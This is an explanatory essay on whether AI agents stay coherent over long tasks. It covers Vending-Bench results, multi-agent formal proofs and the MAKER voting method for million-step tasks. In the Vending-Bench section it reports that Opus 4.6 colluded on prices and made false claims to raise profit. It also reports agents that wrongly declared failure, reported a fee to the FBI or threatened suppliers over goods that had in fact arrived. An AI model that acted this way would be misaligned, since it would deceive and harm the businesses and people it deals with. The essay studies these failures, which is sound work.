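*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can stay coherent over a long run of easy tasks. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and has a second agent stock the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually uses about 25 million tokens. The model's context holds only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent can save notes and look them up.

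Each model had five runs. The table shows averages for the final value of the business, the day sales stopped, and the day the 30,000-token history filled up. One person who did the task for five hours finished with $844.

| Model | Final value | Sales stopped | History full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | Day 102 | Day 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | Day 86 | Day 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | Day 35 | Day 33 |
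| GPT-4o mini | $582 | Day 71 | Day 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | Day 15 | Day 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | Day 8 | Day 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | Day 50 | Day 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | Day 65 | Day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | Day 25 | Day 111 |

The runs differed more than the averages show. Sonnet made the most money overall, but in its worst run it sold nothing. That run went wrong on the delivery date given in an email. Sonnet assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, but they weren't due until later in the day, so the second agent found nothing to stock. Instead of checking again, Sonnet searched for a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. When it saw that the $2 fee was still leaving the account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The software kept prompting Sonnet to continue, and Sonnet kept replying that there was no business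 to run.

Misread deliveries also set off breakdowns in other models. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them. Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money without delivering, though the goods had arrived after the only time it checked. Its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second.

Breakdowns were sometimes temporary. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then reread an old email, noticed that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock them, and started selling again.

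Backlund and Petersson asked whether the breakdowns happened because the history had filled up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the history filled was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input length can't be the whole explanation. This evidence is fragile, because the correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. But the higher figure wouldn't show that a full history causes breakdowns either, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day will reach a later date before either event.

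Vending-Bench also has better evidence that a full history doesn't cause the breakdowns. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its history filled up, while Haiku stopped long before its history was full. The 30,000-token history was also well within the models' limits, since all of them could accept at least 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini did worse with a history of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, although with only five runs per setting, some of that difference could be chance. The transcripts suggest a more ordinary cause: the agent forms a false belief about a delivery and acts on it without checking.

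Several successors have extended the test. *AutoVend* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena version in which several agents compete, each running one machine. Other benchmarks have agents run a supermarket or up to four online stores that share a warehouse. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 on Vending-Bench 2 in February 2026, compared with a previous best of $5,478. Scores on the original test and Vending-Bench 2 aren't directly comparable, but an agent that closed its business after 18 days would be very unlikely to earn that much.

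However, profit is an imperfect measure of coherence. According to the same summary, Opus 4.6 colluded on prices and made false claims, which can raise profits without better planning. An average also doesn't show how many runs collapsed.

### Large teams of agents

Agents have since completed far harder work than running a vending machine. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result settled a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that about 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. If every agent worked the whole time, the search took about 100 years of agent time. But no agent searched for more than 88 hours, and the total could consist of many short traces.

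Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents organized the work of translating the theorem's proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The agents took 11 days and wrote about 6 billion tokens.

The first attempts failed because the agents, after some early progress, soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after they began using Prove2Me, a platform from researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. An agent can look up which statements still need a proof, take one, and split it further if it is too hard. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can find and reuse earlier results. A researcher occasionally told the agents what to work on next.

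The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, using an average of roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem, including failed attempts and coordination. That is long, but within the range of a single reasoning trace. Anthropic also used a separate program to confirm that the theorem in the finished proof was Fermat's Last Theorem, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me. A team of 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first run. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, and a grader checked each proof they submitted. They had an easier start than the first team because Anthropic gave them 59 intermediate statements to aim for and 47 results that the earlier run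 had proved.

The second run used about two million tokens per agent on average, so individual agents evidently remained useful for a long time. But it didn't test one unbroken trace, because new information kept arriving from Lean, the database and other agents. A trace that went wrong also did little harm, because the grader would reject a bad proof and another agent could try again. If agents lost their way on 30% of attempts and failures were independent, the chance of five attempts at the same theorem all failing would be about 0.2%. The finished proof would look the same whether agents broke down on 1% of attempts or 30%, although the run would cost more at the higher rate.

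Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with clear requests and results, and do worse as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy. Theorems suit such exchanges well because the request is a precise statement and a proof checker either accepts or rejects the result.

### A million steps without an error

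In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used an extreme division of labor. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to the model covers one move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The software passes that move and position to the next call and discards the rest, so the prompt stays short. The model's error rate per move barely changed as the researchers added disks, although models that write out the whole solution in one trace usually fail at around eight disks.

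Even at one error in a thousand moves, a million moves would almost certainly include a mistake. MAKER therefore asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. A race that the right answer wins has j + k right votes and j wrong ones, so a particular order of votes has the probability

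pʲ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʲ

Swapping right and wrong gives a race that the wrong answer wins, with probability pʲ × (1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first is always (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever j is. The chance that the vote picks the right move is therefore

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a flawless run.

| Errors per vote | Required lead k | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
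|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 34% |
| 1% | 4 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1 (no real vote) | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 2 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.9% |

MAKER used a lead of three votes, which takes slightly more than three votes per move on average at an error rate of 0.1%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At the same error rate, a billion steps would need a lead of four for a 95% chance of success.

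The calculation assumes that errors are independent. To check, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move it got wrong both times. This is a weak test because, at an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten mistakes. In the full run, some moves were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

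MAKER reduces shared errors by discarding any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Beyond about 700 tokens, the error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten, and the model often reasoned in circles. Discarding these replies hardly changed the average error rate, since they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A long reply is a useful sign of trouble in this task because each step needs only a short answer, but the same rule would discard good work on a hard mathematics problem.

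Voting also lowers accuracy on any step where the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong one 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time. One such step in a million is enough to ruin the run. With voting, the wrong answers from the small model that kept misapplying the rule for divisibility by 11 would probably have outvoted its rare correct ones.

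The method requires a task that can be split into separate steps. The Tower of Hanoi qualifies because a short list of disk positions contains everything that matters about the past. In a large program, the next change may depend on a decision made weeks earlier and on the reasons for it. If each call covers many moves, two correct replies must match on all of them, and such matches become rare. By the paper's formula, with a 1% error rate, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would make the run about 23,000 times as expensive.

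Voting also requires a way to tell whether two versions of a step agree. MAKER counts two votes as equal only if they are identical, which works for a step like "move disk 3 to peg 2". Two correct lines of a proof may use different words or methods, so a program would need another way to compare them. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model for this, but its mistakes would then affect the vote.

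MAKER's prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. In preliminary tests, a version in which agents also divided up the problem showed promise on multiplying large numbers. MAKER shows that a system can carry out a long task reliably without a reliable long trace, at least when someone has already found the right way to divide the task.

### Practical measures for long work

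An outside check is the most valuable addition to a long run because it doesn't depend on the model noticing its own mistake. For the delivery van with twelve stops, a short program could reject any proposed route that broke the 40-crate limit or missed the pharmacy's deadline, even if the model had forgotten those conditions. For Sonnet's vending machine, the check would have been a second look at the inventory. Checks cover only what someone thought to test, and Anthropic's staff complained that Opus 4.6 missed consequences of its changes that the tests didn't cover.

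Agents also need a record of what they have established that is separate from the trace. In Prove2Me's graph, a statement counts as proved only once Lean has accepted its proof. Ordinary notes are less reliable, since an agent may record a false belief or never read the notes again. In Vending-Bench, Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but didn't retrieve them.

An agent can start afresh if it keeps a good record of its work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. When a session ended, the next could continue from the shared code. Starting again removes loops and bad assumptions from the context, but it also removes anything the agent failed to write down, including its reasons for rejecting an approach. The next session may then repeat the same mistake.

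Smaller subtasks limit how much work a breakdown can destroy. They also require agents to pass on information more often, so a subtask should end where its result is easy to state and check. A theorem or a passing software test is usually a better stopping point than an arbitrary number of tokens.

Long runs need a token limit for each subtask, so that a loop can't use up the whole budget. When a subtask reaches its limit, a new attempt can start from the last verified state. The software should also save every version that passes its tests, so that the agent can't lose a working solution by continuing to change it. Neither measure can undo an email the agent has sent or a payment it has made, so those actions need a check beforehand.
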